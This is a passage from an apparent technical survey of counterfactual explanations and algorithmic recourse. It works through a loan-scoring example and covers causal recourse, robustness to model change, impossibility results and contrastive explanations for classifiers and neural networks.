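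Justification is a weaker requirement than realism. In the loan model, all approved inputs form one connected region, so they are all justified if the model has correctly approved at least one real applicant. That includes an applicant with no income and a debt of minus £12,000, who scores 0.02. Laugel and colleagues also report early experiments suggesting that adversarial examples pass the test. The test can detect isolated pockets, but it can't show that the new outcome would be right.

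### What a person can change

Even a realistic counterfactual can be impossible to act on. The survey by Karimi and colleagues describes a doctoral student from the Middle East who is refused a US visa. Many successful applicants have the same academic record and a different birthplace, but the student can't change where they were born.

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu) uses a grid of permitted changes to rule out advice that people can't follow. Some features, such as birthplace, can't change. Others can change in only one direction, such as having a doctorate, which a person can gain but not lose. A linear model offers everyone recourse if it uses only features people can freely change and doesn't give everyone the same outcome, but adding a single unchangeable feature may leave some people without recourse.

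This makes it possible to audit the model as well as the advice. Ustun and colleagues measure the difficulty of a set of changes by its largest shift in percentile rank. For someone who has to move from the 40th to the 60th percentile of income and make only smaller shifts elsewhere, the difficulty is 0.20. On credit-card data from 30,000 people, they trained models with increasingly strong penalties on the number of features used. Accuracy hardly changed, but the median difficulty rose from 0.20 to 0.39 and some people lost all recourse. They traced this loss to a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted. A lender could replace it with one that covered only recent defaults.

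Another experiment left people under 35 out of the training data, because young adults often lack the credit history needed to appear in such datasets. The median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.66 under the resulting model, compared with 0.14 under a model trained on everyone.

The same work also shows the limits of actionability. One list of changes for a 28-year-old included having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none. A person could make that change, but it wouldn't make them a better borrower.

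### Following a change through its effects

The £40,000 counterfactual assumes that the applicant's debt stays at £15,000 while their income rises. In practice, someone who earns more may pay off some of what they owe. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, propose searching for the least costly action instead of the nearest input, and using a *structural causal model* to work out what each action would do. This is a set of equations that give each feature in terms of its causes. Suppose that debt depends on income as follows:

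D = 2.1 − 0.2·I + U

U stands for everything else that affects a person's debt, such as past illness or spending habits. The method has three steps.

The first step, *abduction*, infers the background factors from what the lender already knows. The applicant has I = 3 and D = 1.5, so U = 1.5 − 2.1 + 0.6 = 0. The second step, *action*, sets income to a new value and leaves U and the debt equation alone. The third step, *prediction*, works out the effects. Debt becomes 2.1 − 0.2·I, and the score becomes

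s = 0.4·I − 0.6·(2.1 − 0.2·I) − 0.7 = 0.52·I − 1.96

This reaches 0 at an income of about £37,692, when the debt has fallen to about £13,462. The applicant needs their income to rise by about £7,692 instead of £10,000, because each extra pound of income now helps both directly and by reducing debt.

The first step matters because people with the same income can differ in their background factors. An applicant who earns £30,000 but owes £20,000 has U = 0.5 and would need an income of £43,462, compared with £47,500 if debt stayed fixed. In this model, income affects debt but paying off debt doesn't raise income, so the applicant who wants to change only their debt must still reduce it to about £8,333.

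If income had the opposite effect on debt, the ordinary counterfactual would fail. Suppose a better job requires a car loan, so that D = 0.6 + 0.3·I. The applicant starts from the same position, but when their income reaches £40,000 they owe £18,000, and the model refuses them again with a score of −0.18. They would need to earn about £48,182 to be approved. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, acting on a counterfactual is guaranteed to work only if the features the person changes have no effect on other features.

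They also tested the idea on 50 people classed as risky by models trained on German credit data. Acting on ordinary counterfactuals took more effort on average than following the causal method's recommendations: 39% more with logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree. For one 32-year-old man, the nearest counterfactual amounted to waiting six years. The causal method recommended waiting one year and asking for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period.

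These savings depend on the causal model being accurate. Karimi and colleagues assumed which features cause which, and estimated the size of each effect by fitting regressions to the data. In their later survey, Karimi and colleagues stress that observational data alone can't identify the causal model, and that nobody can guarantee recourse without knowing that model fully. The causal advice requires a smaller rise in income, but fails if that rise doesn't reduce debt as assumed. If the loan applicant earns £37,692 but still owes £15,000, they score −0.09 and the decision model refuses them, although it would have approved them at £40,000. A lender could reduce this risk by stating both values: "earn £37,692 and owe no more than £13,462". The decision model would approve an applicant who met both conditions, whether or not higher income reduces debt.

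### Assumptions behind the advice

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies four assumptions behind such explanations. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. Suppose a model uses income and length of employment. An applicant who is told to earn more and does so by changing jobs resets their length of employment, and may still be refused. Waiting for a pay rise increases both, so a smaller rise than the explanation specifies may be enough.

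A causal model could represent changing jobs as one action with two effects. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge the issue but leave it to later work. The model would also need to include time, because six months of extra work to earn a rise makes little sense if six more months in the job would have been enough to change the decision anyway.

The second assumption is that the spread of the training data can put different features on a common scale. In the loan example, a different spread of debts among other applicants switched the advice from raising income to reducing debt. Measuring changes in percentiles doesn't solve this, because by default it treats a shift of ten percentiles as equally hard for every feature. The third assumption is that a decision can be treated separately from the rest of a person's life. Someone who spends all their savings paying down debt to get this loan might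 lack the deposit for a flat.

The fourth assumption is that the model is stable, has only two outcomes and is *monotonic*, meaning that increasing a helpful feature never makes the outcome worse. If the model isn't monotonic, an applicant who earns more than the income given in the explanation could be refused again. Lenders also retrain their models, so the advice can be out of date before the applicant has acted on it.

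A lender could ask people about their circumstances, or offer several options and let them choose. FACE's deletable links and DiCE's varied counterfactuals help with this. But Barocas and colleagues point out that to suit its advice to a person's life, a lender has to collect more private information about them, while a lender that doesn't ask has to decide what is good for them. Offering more options partly avoids these problems, but every option reveals something about the model, which the lender may want to keep secret. These conflicts are about what the lender and the applicant should know about each other, so better algorithms can't remove them.

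### Changing the score or the outcome

Suppose the applicant pays off £6,700 of debt by borrowing from a relative, and the new debt doesn't appear in the lender's records. The model now approves the loan, but the applicant owes as much as before and is no more likely to repay. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022), König and colleagues distinguish acceptance by the model from improvement in the outcome the model is meant to predict. Models often use features that predict an outcome without causing it, and changing such a feature can win acceptance without improving the outcome. For example, certain keywords in a CV may be associated with skill, but adding them doesn't make anyone more skilled.

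Karimi and colleagues' method has the same problem. It models the causal links between features, but its recommendations are still meant only to change the prediction. König and colleagues instead recommend changes that should improve the real outcome, and they design the model that judges people afterwards so that improvement leads to acceptance. This addresses the problem with the late-payment advice, but the lender must know what causes repayment as well as how the features affect one another. It may also require more of applicants, some of whom simply want the loan.

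*The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) examines how a model's accuracy changes when many people act on its advice. It considers two extremes. In the *compliant* case, people who change their features become as likely to repay a loan as others who have the same features. In the *defiant* case, their features change but their chance of repaying doesn't. The defiant case can include people who follow the advice in good faith.

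If a lender refuses 100 applicants who each have a 10% chance of repaying, about 10 of the refusals are mistakes. Suppose all 100 then move to the decision boundary and the model approves them. If the model was as accurate as possible to begin with, people already on the boundary have a 50% chance of repaying. The lender then makes about 50 mistakes if the applicants' own chance rises to 50% (the compliant case) and about 90 if it stays at 10% (the defiant case). Fokkema and colleagues prove that such a model's error rate rises in both cases whenever some refused people act on the advice, provided that larger changes are harder to make. In their experiments on artificial and real data, errors increased in a large majority of cases.

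Their conclusion that recourse is "not reliably beneficial" depends on what counts as a benefit. In the compliant example, the number of people who would repay rises from 10 to 50, and all 50 get a loan where none did before. Another 50 borrow and default. Someone who cares mainly about access to credit might accept that, but a lender probably wouldn't, and the people who default may be worse off than if the lender had refused them.

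A lender could also recommend points further inside the approval region. If 95% of people at the recommended point repay, the compliant case produces about 5 mistakes per 100 people, fewer than the original 10. Fokkema and colleagues argue that existing methods avoid the problem only by luck, because realism constraints check how common a case is, not how often such people repay. FACE's minimum predicted probability could serve as a check on repayment if the model's probabilities were accurate. However, applicants must do more to reach safer targets, and in the defiant case these targets don't reduce the errors.

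Lenders may anticipate recourse by making their models stricter. Fokkema and colleagues show that in the defiant case this returns the error rate to its level without recourse, so the applicants' effort benefits nobody. In the compliant case, the error rate falls. Which case a lender is closer to depends on whether the features its model uses cause repayment or are only correlated with it, and the lender has to study borrowers as well as its model to find out.

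## When a counterfactual stops being true

The smallest change that alters a decision moves the input just across the decision boundary, so a small shift in the boundary can reverse the decision again. Suppose the loan applicant spends two years raising their income from £30,000 to £40,000 and still owes £15,000. Meanwhile the lender retrains its model on newer data, and the constant that the model subtracts rises from 0.7 to 0.75. The applicant now scores 1.6 − 0.9 − 0.75 = −0.05, and the lender refuses them again.

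An income of £41,250 would have been enough under both models, so a margin of £1,250 would have protected the applicant. But they would have had to earn the extra money whether or not the lender retrained. Each further rise of 0.01 in the constant adds £250 to the income needed, so advice that stays valid under larger changes requires a higher income.

A counterfactual with no margin also reveals little about the model. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that, if the model could be any continuous function, a counterfactual is uninformative unless some form of stability holds around it or around the original input. The proof works because a continuous function can pass through any finite set of points. For example, a model that approves an applicant with an income of £40,000 could still reject the same applicant at £40,100.

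The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four ways a counterfactual can fail. The model may change, several models may fit the data equally well, people may follow the advice imprecisely, or a small difference in the original input may lead to very different advice.

### Retraining

A counterfactual is stable under model change if it keeps its outcome whenever the new model differs only slightly from the old one. The best-known method for achieving this is ROAR, which Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, based on techniques for defending models against attack. It looks for the input x″ that minimises

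max over δ in Δ of [ ℓ(f_{w+δ}(x″), 1) + λ·c(x, x″) ]

where w stands for the model's weights, δ for a change in them, and Δ for the set of changes the advice should withstand. The loss ℓ penalises inputs that the changed model would refuse, and c is the cost of moving from x to x″. (Here λ multiplies the cost, whereas in the 2017 search it multiplied the prediction error.)

If each of the three numbers in the loan formula could move by up to 0.05, the worst case for the applicant would be an income weight of 0.35, a debt weight of 0.65 and a constant of 0.75. The applicant would then need an income of £49,286, so the required rise would nearly double, from £10,000 to £19,286.

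ROAR repeatedly finds the change in the model's weights that would move its output for the proposed counterfactual furthest from the desired result, then adjusts the counterfactual to compensate. For a neural network, it uses a linear approximation of the network around the original input.

Upadhyay and colleagues generated advice with one model and checked it against a second, which was trained on a corrected version of German credit data, on US small-business loans from a different period, or on data about students from a different school. With logistic regression, 54%, 31% and 29% of the 2017 search's counterfactuals remained valid, compared with 94%, 98% and 67% of ROAR's. On average, ROAR's advice required three times as much effort on the credit data and 30% more on the student data. On the business loans, the average measured effort fell slightly, from 3.57 to 3.14, which suggests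 that the 2017 search had missed easier changes. An integer-programming method found changes that scored only 1.50, but just 16% of them remained valid.

### What a guarantee covers

A guarantee is a proof that the advice remains valid for every model in a stated set, or with at least a stated probability. A heuristic only tends to produce stable advice. ROAR tries to optimize for the worst model in a set, but its algorithm is a heuristic because its alternating steps may not reach the best answer. Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025) prove in *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* that the problem is non-convex even for linear models, so a step-by-step search can stop at an answer that is only locally best.

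They also give an exact algorithm for linear models. If the changes in the weights can add up to at most 0.05, the most damaging option is to spend the whole amount on the feature with the largest value. For the loan applicant that is income, whose weight falls to 0.35, and they need £45,714. The algorithm therefore solves one easy problem for each feature and direction of change and keeps the best result. (The theorem also covers other measures of total change, such as Euclidean distance, but the sketched proof works only for the sum. Under a Euclidean limit, spreading the change over several weights does more damage.)

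With logistic regression, ROAR's combined total for worst-case loss and the size of the recommended change was between 21% and 2,500% above the optimum. Some of the apparent disadvantage of stable counterfactuals therefore comes from ROAR's poor search.

Even an exact guarantee covers only the model changes it was defined for. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) tested counterfactuals from eight methods against eight kinds of model change, using 1,000 altered neural networks for each of four datasets. Small random shifts in the parameters changed 0.95% of the networks' predictions on average, while retraining on a resampled dataset changed 4.92%. One method, APΔS, has a probabilistic guarantee against small parameter shifts. On breast-cancer data, 94% of its counterfactuals stayed valid after such shifts, but only 11% stayed valid after retraining from a new random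 starting point.

RobX, which checks that the current model also gives the desired outcome for inputs near the counterfactual, did much better. At least 99.4% of its counterfactuals survived every kind of change on every dataset. They were also among the more distant from the original inputs, but extra distance did not always help. On home-equity loan data, a stricter version of RobX's check raised the average distance from 0.96 to 1.37 with no real gain in stability.

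Survival rates can also mislead if they leave out advice that never worked. On wine-quality data, 27% of the counterfactuals ROAR proposed were invalid under the original model. Of the valid ones, 93% survived, so only 68% of requests led to lasting advice.

Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, offer another probabilistic guarantee, which requires the prediction for the new input to have high confidence and low variance. But any method designed for small changes can fail if conditions keep changing in one direction. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) shows that trends invalidate both ordinary and robust recourse, and that a forecast fitted to historical data partly solves the problem. The lender's own advice may contribute to the change. The doctoral thesis *Mathematical foundations of explainable AI and advances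 in bandit optimisation* shows that people who act on explanations alter the data, which can eventually invalidate the explanations.

### Several equally good models

A lender may have several models that fit its past data about equally well, which statisticians call a Rashomon set. No change in the data is needed for these models to disagree about a counterfactual. Suppose the lender's alternative to the original formula is

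s = 0.2·I − 0.8·D + 0.1

Both models refuse the applicant. If the applicant's income rises to £40,000, the original model approves them, but the alternative scores them −0.3 and still refuses. If they instead cut their debt to £8,333, both models approve. Stability can therefore depend on which counterfactual the lender recommends, as well as on its margin.

Jiang and colleagues define stability here as validity across a chosen group of models. One remedy combines several neural networks into a single large one and uses an exact solver to find a change that works for all of them. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, avoid listing the models. They approximate the Rashomon set of a linear model with an ellipsoid around the best-fitting weights θ̂, and require

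θ̂·x − √(2ε · xᵀH⁻¹x) ≥ t

where t is the score needed for approval and ε is how much worse than the best model a model may fit. The matrix H records how quickly the fit worsens as the weights change. The square root is therefore a safety margin, and it is larger for inputs on which equally good models disagree more.

On one credit dataset, all of ElliCE's counterfactuals remained valid for every retrained neural network, compared with 83% for a rival method, T:Rex. ElliCE's counterfactuals were farther from the original input, at an average distance of 3.53 versus 3.12 for T:Rex. Turbal and colleagues prove that a larger ε always requires a more distant counterfactual. For neural networks, they apply the ellipsoid only to the last layer and treat the earlier layers as fixed, so the guarantee doesn't cover full retraining.

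Uncertainty about cause and effect can rule out safe advice. Suppose the model scored only debt and the applicant could change only their income. The data may show that income and debt are related without showing which affects the other. If income affects debt, a pay rise might lead to approval, but if debt affects income, no pay rise will. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) proves that in such cases no action works under every causal graph that fits the data.

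### Imprecise execution

People can rarely follow advice exactly. An applicant who aims for £40,000 and reaches £39,800 is still rejected. Jiang and colleagues call a counterfactual stable in this sense if any small deviation from it still leads to the desired decision.

*Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (2022) reports that small deviations invalidated the advice from four standard methods up to 50% of the time on average, and 61% of the time at worst. The 50% figure is about what one would expect, because if a model is linear and people are as likely to overshoot as to fall short, half of those who aim exactly at the boundary will fail to reach it.

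One remedy is to let people choose how much risk of failure they will accept. If the applicant's final income is normally distributed around their target with a standard deviation of £2,000, they would need to aim for about £42,560 to keep the risk to 10%, or about £43,290 to keep it to 5%.

Protecting a counterfactual against imprecise execution does not necessarily protect it against retraining. In the loan model, falling £1,250 short on income lowers any applicant's score by 0.05 points. But if retraining shifts all three numbers in the formula by 0.05 in the worst direction, the loss depends on the applicant's income and debt. Someone who reached the boundary with £40,000 of income and £15,000 of debt loses 0.325 points, while someone who reached it with £100,000 and £55,000 loses 0.825.

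### Similar people, different advice

The remaining source of failure is inconsistency. Two similar people who receive the same decision should receive similar counterfactuals. If they don't, the advice may still be valid for each, but one may face a much harder task for no good reason. Jiang and colleagues report that realistic counterfactuals tend to vary less between similar inputs.

In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed that a model's owner could exploit this inconsistency. They trained neural networks for which the average change needed to get a favourable decision was usually similar in two groups, so an auditor comparing the groups would see little sign of unfairness. However, adjusting the favoured group's inputs by a small, fixed amount before the search produced advice that required much smaller changes. In one example,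 the adjustment was half a year in a man's age.

The largest effect was in a model that uses US data to label communities as having a high or low risk of violent crime. With the 2017 search, the average distance from the high-risk to the low-risk label was 35.7 for majority-Black communities and 35.3 for others. After the hidden change, the distance for the others fell to 1.8, a 20-fold reduction. The model's accuracy was 80.9%, close to an ordinary network's 81.2%. With three other search methods, the distance fell by a factor of 2.3 to 4.5 on these data. With all four methods, it roughly halved on German credit data.

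Slack and colleagues measured these distances from the original inputs, so the closer counterfactuals already existed and the search had missed them. An exact solver would have found them, but these networks had over 100,000 weights, far more than the small networks on which Ignatiev and colleagues tested their solver. Starting the search from a randomly shifted input reduced the 20-fold advantage to 1.2-fold, although the network trained for that test was only 75.3% accurate. Using fewer features in the search or a smaller network also weakened the manipulation.

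### Why some advice has to jump

Even an honest lender with a perfect solver can't always give similar people similar advice. Suppose a lender offers unsecured loans of up to £5,000 and secured loans of £15,000 or more, and refuses every request in between. Applicants can change the amount they request by at most £6,000. Someone who asks for £8,000 must ask for less to get a loan, and someone who asks for £12,000 must ask for more. Someone who asks for between £9,000 and £11,000 can do either.

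Now suppose the advice is a single number, the recommended change in the amount requested, and varies continuously with that amount. It is negative at £8,000 and positive at £12,000, so it must be zero somewhere in between. The advice to an applicant at that point would be to change nothing, although they could get a loan by asking for either more or less.

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove a general version of this result in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*. An *attribution* gives each feature a weight, and together the weights form a direction in which to move. A counterfactual counts as an attribution because the difference between the new input and the old one is also a direction. An attribution method is *recourse sensitive* if it points towards a good enough outcome within the person's reach whenever one exists. They show that, for any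 limit on how far people can move and almost any way of measuring what they want, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous in the input.

The proof assumes that an explanation gives each person exactly one direction. It also depends on the limit on movement, because without that limit the lender could advise everyone to ask for more. The model can be as simple as a quadratic function of one feature.

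Simple models can avoid the problem. Fokkema and colleagues prove that if the approved region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two approved inputs stays inside it, the nearest counterfactual is always unique and moves continuously with the input. The original loan model satisfies this condition, and so do ElliCE's counterfactuals for linear models. Turbal and colleagues prove that these counterfactuals never move further than the input does, but they can't guarantee this for the inputs of a neural network.

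When the approved region surrounds the refused one, two people who are almost identical can have very different nearest counterfactuals. If the model refuses everyone inside a circle of radius 1, two people 0.02 apart on opposite sides of the centre have nearest counterfactuals at opposite points on the circle, 2 units apart. People rarely have two equally near counterfactuals, but Fokkema and colleagues point out that many may be close to such a tie.

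Methods that are always continuous must sometimes fail to provide recourse. SmoothGrad, which averages a model's slope over random points around the input, returns zero at the bottom of a quadratic curve, where moving either way would raise the score. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in practice when they tested lists of important features like those lenders give rejected applicants. They concluded that people couldn't reliably use the lists to obtain recourse.

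Two impossibility results from 2026 rest on different assumptions. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* considers models whose output changes abruptly. If explanations must differ whenever outputs differ substantially, they must change abruptly too. In Fokkema and colleagues' theorem, the model is continuous and only the advice changes abruptly. *The Attribution Impossibility* considers stability across models. When features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rank them differently, so no ranking method can reflect each model, give the same ranking for all of them and order every pair of features.

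The most direct way to avoid Fokkema and colleagues' theorem is to stop assuming a single direction. The lender could give everyone who requests between £9,000 and £11,000 both options, so that nobody receives useless advice to change nothing. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) develops this idea and shows that sets of counterfactuals can have stability guarantees. Because a complete set may be infinite, the method returns a small, varied selection that approximates it.

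## Why this class and not another

A refused loan applicant has only one other outcome to ask about. Many classifiers choose among three or more, and a change that leads to one alternative may not lead to another. Amgoud and Cooper illustrate this with a small classifier that decides where to take a friend, given the temperature and the friend's favourite activity:

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
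|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

The classifier picks the mountain on a mild day with a friend who likes climbing. If the friend asks "why not the beach?", the answer is that the day isn't hot. The friend's tastes don't matter here, because the classifier never picks the beach on a mild day. If the friend asks "why not the cinema?", there are three answers. The classifier would have picked the cinema if the day were freezing, if the friend preferred reading, or if the friend preferred skiing. Combining these changes doesn't always give the cinema, since the classifier picks the mountain on a freezing day with a friend who likes skiing.

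### What fixes a decision and what can change it

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) define two kinds of answer in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* and prove that each determines the other. An *abductive explanation* is a minimal set of the input's feature values such that every input with those values gets the same decision. A *contrastive set* is a minimal set of features that can be changed to alter the decision while the other features stay the same.

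For a climber on a mild day, "mild" alone doesn't fix the decision, because someone who reads instead of climbing would go to the cinema. "Climbing" alone doesn't fix it either, because a climber would go to the beach on a hot day. The only abductive explanation is therefore "mild and climbing". Changing either the temperature or the activity alone can alter the decision, so there are two contrastive sets, {temperature} and {activity}.

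A *hitting set* for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them, and it is minimal if removing any member would leave some set unhit. The only minimal hitting set for the two contrastive sets, {temperature} and {activity}, is {temperature, activity}, which is the abductive explanation. Either feature alone is enough to hit {temperature, activity}, so its minimal hitting sets are the two contrastive sets.

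The same argument works for any classifier. A set of feature values fixes a decision exactly when every input with a different outcome differs from the original in at least one of them, so it must include a feature from every contrastive set. Likewise, changing some features can alter the decision exactly when the remaining features don't fix it, which happens when the changed features include at least one from every abductive explanation.

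Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a low income who also has a recent default or no fixed address, and an applicant has all three problems. The abductive explanations are {income, default} and {income, address}. The contrastive sets are {income} and {default, address}. Income appears in every abductive explanation, so changing it alone can reverse the refusal. An applicant who can't raise their income has to fix both of the other problems.

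Programs can also compute one kind of explanation from the other. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that collecting contrastive sets and finding their smallest hitting set is often faster than searching directly for the smallest abductive explanation. Contrastive sets also tend to be much smaller. In the 2026 tests by Ignatiev and colleagues, abductive explanations averaged 9.0 features for tree ensembles and 19.7 for neural networks, while contrastive sets averaged about two for both.

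Listing contrastive sets can expose a flaw in a model. In the 2020 work, Ignatiev and colleagues trained a tree ensemble to tell real handwritten digits from ones made by a generative network. SHAP, a popular method that scores each feature's importance, highlighted some pixels at the images' edges, but its scores didn't show why those pixels mattered. The contrastive sets showed that changing a single edge pixel could reverse the decision. The generative network sometimes left grey pixels at the edges, which real digits rarely have, and the classifier relied on them.

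The hitting-set result holds only for the question "why not any other outcome?" If the foil is the beach, the only contrastive set is {temperature}, and its minimal hitting set is temperature alone. But mild weather only rules out the beach and doesn't guarantee the mountain. The result holds again if the mountain and the cinema count as a single outcome, "not the beach".

### Five types of counterfactual

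Papers in this area use "sufficient reason" in opposite senses. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) uses it for an abductive explanation, so the sufficient reason for the mountain is "mild and climbing". Amgoud and Cooper use it for values that would lead to a different outcome, so "hot" is a sufficient reason *against* the mountain. Some authors use "necessary reason" for a contrastive set, whose change can alter the decision, but Amgoud and Cooper require that the change always alters it.

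They start from nine properties, or axioms, that a method for producing counterfactuals might have. Two are the weak and strong validity described earlier. The others are:

- *Success*: the method returns at least one answer for every input.
- *Non-triviality*: it never returns an empty answer.
- *Equivalence*: inputs with the same outcome get the same answers.
- *Feasibility*: answers contain only values that the input has.
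- *Novelty*: answers contain only values that the input lacks.
- *Coreness*: answers contain only values common to every input with that outcome.
- *Sceptical validity*: replacing all the values in an answer changes the outcome, whatever the new values are.

Amgoud and Cooper prove that seven combinations of these axioms are impossible. For example, no method can satisfy success, feasibility and weak validity together. If an answer contains only values that the input already has, putting them into the input doesn't change the outcome. A method must therefore list either the current values that would have to change or the new values that would have to replace them.

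Success, non-triviality, equivalence and feasibility also can't all be satisfied together. The mild day with a climber and the freezing day with a skier both lead to the mountain, but they share no values, so only an empty explanation could be made from the values of either one. A method that always explains a decision using the input's own values therefore can't give the whole class the same non-empty explanation.

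The compatible axioms lead to five types of counterfactual. The table gives the smallest answers of each type for the mild day and the climber.

| Type | What it claims | Smallest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | No input that lacks any of these values gets this outcome | none |
| Sceptical necessary reason | Replacing these values in this input always changes the outcome | mild; climbing |
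| Global sufficient reason | No input with these values gets this outcome | hot; reading; freezing and climbing; mild and skiing |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | As above, and this input has none of these values | hot; reading |
| Credulous sufficient reason | Putting these new values into this input changes the outcome | hot; freezing; reading; skiing |

"Skiing" shows the difference between the last two types. It would change the decision on this mild day, but skiers do go to the mountain when it is freezing. Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods, including those that search for the closest counterfactual, produce credulous sufficient reasons. These are the weakest of the three kinds of sufficient reason, but at least one always exists. The beach has a global necessary reason, "hot", but the mountain has none.

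Amgoud and Cooper think that necessary reasons, when they exist, suit people better because people like short explanations. For a hot day and a climber, there is one global necessary reason but eight global sufficient reasons. They cite psychological research on brevity but did not test the five types on people. A short answer can leave out what the person wants to know. From "If it had not been mild", the friend learns that the plan would have changed, but not whether they would have gone to the beach or the cinema.

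None of the five types specifies a foil. "Hot" and "reading" are both sufficient reasons against the mountain, but "hot" leads to the beach and "reading" to the cinema. The guaranteed counterfactuals that Ignatiev and colleagues introduced in 2026 can specify the new class. For the beach, the answer would be "make the day hot", which works for every activity. For the cinema, one answer would be "make the day freezing and keep the activity as climbing".

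How much such a guarantee covers depends on the model. In tree ensembles, an average of 58% of the features could take any value without affecting the new outcome. In neural networks, the average was 17%, and 22% of the answers covered only a single input. When a dataset had more than two classes, a change to any other class counted in these tests, so they don't show how much harder it is to guarantee a particular class.

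### What is missing from the input

Solvers can provide such guarantees only for fairly small models. For larger neural networks, researchers have mostly used gradients, which show how the outputs respond to small changes in the input.

In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) borrow an idea from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia. If the patient has no chills and isn't coughing up sputum, the doctor will probably diagnose flu. The symptoms that are present are *pertinent positives*, and those whose absence matters are *pertinent negatives*.

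In an image of a handwritten digit, a black pixel counts as absent. To find a pertinent negative for an image x, the method looks for an addition δ that minimises

c·f(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

where

f(δ) = max(score of the original class − highest score of any other class, −κ)

and both scores are for the altered image x + δ. The first term, f, falls as another class overtakes the original one, and stops falling once it leads by κ. The next two terms keep the addition small, and the first of them also favours changing few pixels. In the last term, AE is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on real digits reconstructs unrealistic images badly, so this term penalises them. The constants c, β and γ set the weight of each part.

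For one image of a 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top. Adding it would have changed the classification to a 5. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual. The main difference is that the 2018 method can only add to the image.

The method finds a pertinent positive by searching for a small part of the image that still gets the original class when every other pixel is black. Dhurandhar and colleagues call this part sufficient, but it is not an abductive explanation, which would guarantee the class whatever the other pixels were. Adding the line to the 3 changes the class even though the pertinent positive stays in place. By the hitting-set result, any abductive explanation of the 3 must include at least one of the black pixels that the line would fill.

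Dhurandhar and colleagues also tried the method on a company's invoices, which a neural network had classified as low, medium or high risk. Experts reviewed 45 invoices and accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives, compared with 88.2% and 86.6% of the explanations from two existing methods, a difference of only one or two invoices. They also accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives. Expert agreement shows that an explanation is sensible, but not that it is faithful to the network. As a separate check, the researchers ran the altered inputs through the network. Every pertinent positive kept the original class, and every pertinent negative changed it.

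For one medium-risk invoice, the pertinent negative was that the vendor did not appear on any list of forbidden parties. If the vendor had appeared on one, the network would have classified the invoice as high risk. This explains why the risk was not high, but a vendor would probably want to know why it was not low. The method sets the foil automatically, because f compares the original class with whichever other class scores highest. The user could set the foil if f instead used the score of a class the user chose.

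### Separating fact from foil inside a network

A typical neural classifier turns its input into a list of numbers, h, called a representation. Its last layer has a list of weights, w, for each class, and multiplies the two lists together to get that class's score. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, use this structure to isolate what separates two classes. They take the difference between the two sets of weights,

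u = w_fact − w_foil

so that the model prefers the fact exactly when u·h is positive. They then project h onto u:

C(h) = (u·h / u·u) u

The projection removes everything that supports both classes equally. Suppose a model that identifies occupations represents each biography with two numbers, one for medical language and one for dental language, and one biography has h = (3, 1). The weights are (2, 2) for "dentist", (2, 0) for "surgeon" and (0, 0) for "accountant". When the foil is "surgeon", u = (0, 2) and the projection is (0, 1), so the medical language disappears. When the foil is "accountant", u = (2, 2) and the projection is (2, 2), so both kinds of language count.

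To test whether a feature matters for a particular contrast, Jacovi and colleagues remove it and measure

p_fact/(p_fact + p_foil) − q_fact/(q_fact + q_foil)

where p and q are the model's probabilities before and after the removal. If "paralegal" falls from 60% to 30% while "attorney" stays at 20%, the result is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15. Each fraction depends only on u·h, which the projection preserves, so this measure gives the same result with or without the projection.

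One study measured how removing information about gender affected a language model trained to recognise 27 occupations from short biographies. The effect was by far the largest, at 0.804, when the model had chosen "paralegal" and the foil was "attorney". The next largest was 0.225, for "professor" rather than "teacher". In the data, 9% of the paralegals and 62% of the attorneys were men. The model therefore seems to use gender to separate jobs whose descriptions are otherwise alike. An explanation of "paralegal" without a foil could easily miss this.

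The size of the effect is less certain. When Jacovi and colleagues instead masked names and pronouns in the text, the average effect for the same pair was only 0.105. The difference may arise because other words in a biography still reveal gender, or because removing gender from the representation also removes other useful information. The method removes only patterns a linear model can detect, and the test covers only the last layer.

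Another experiment shows how much the foil can matter. The model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models often treat shared words as a sign that the second sentence follows. When Jacovi and colleagues removed information about this overlap, the effect was 0.433 with "neither" as the foil but only 0.006 with "contradicts". Word overlap therefore helped the model rule out "neither" but had almost no role in ruling out "contradicts".

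### One word rather than another

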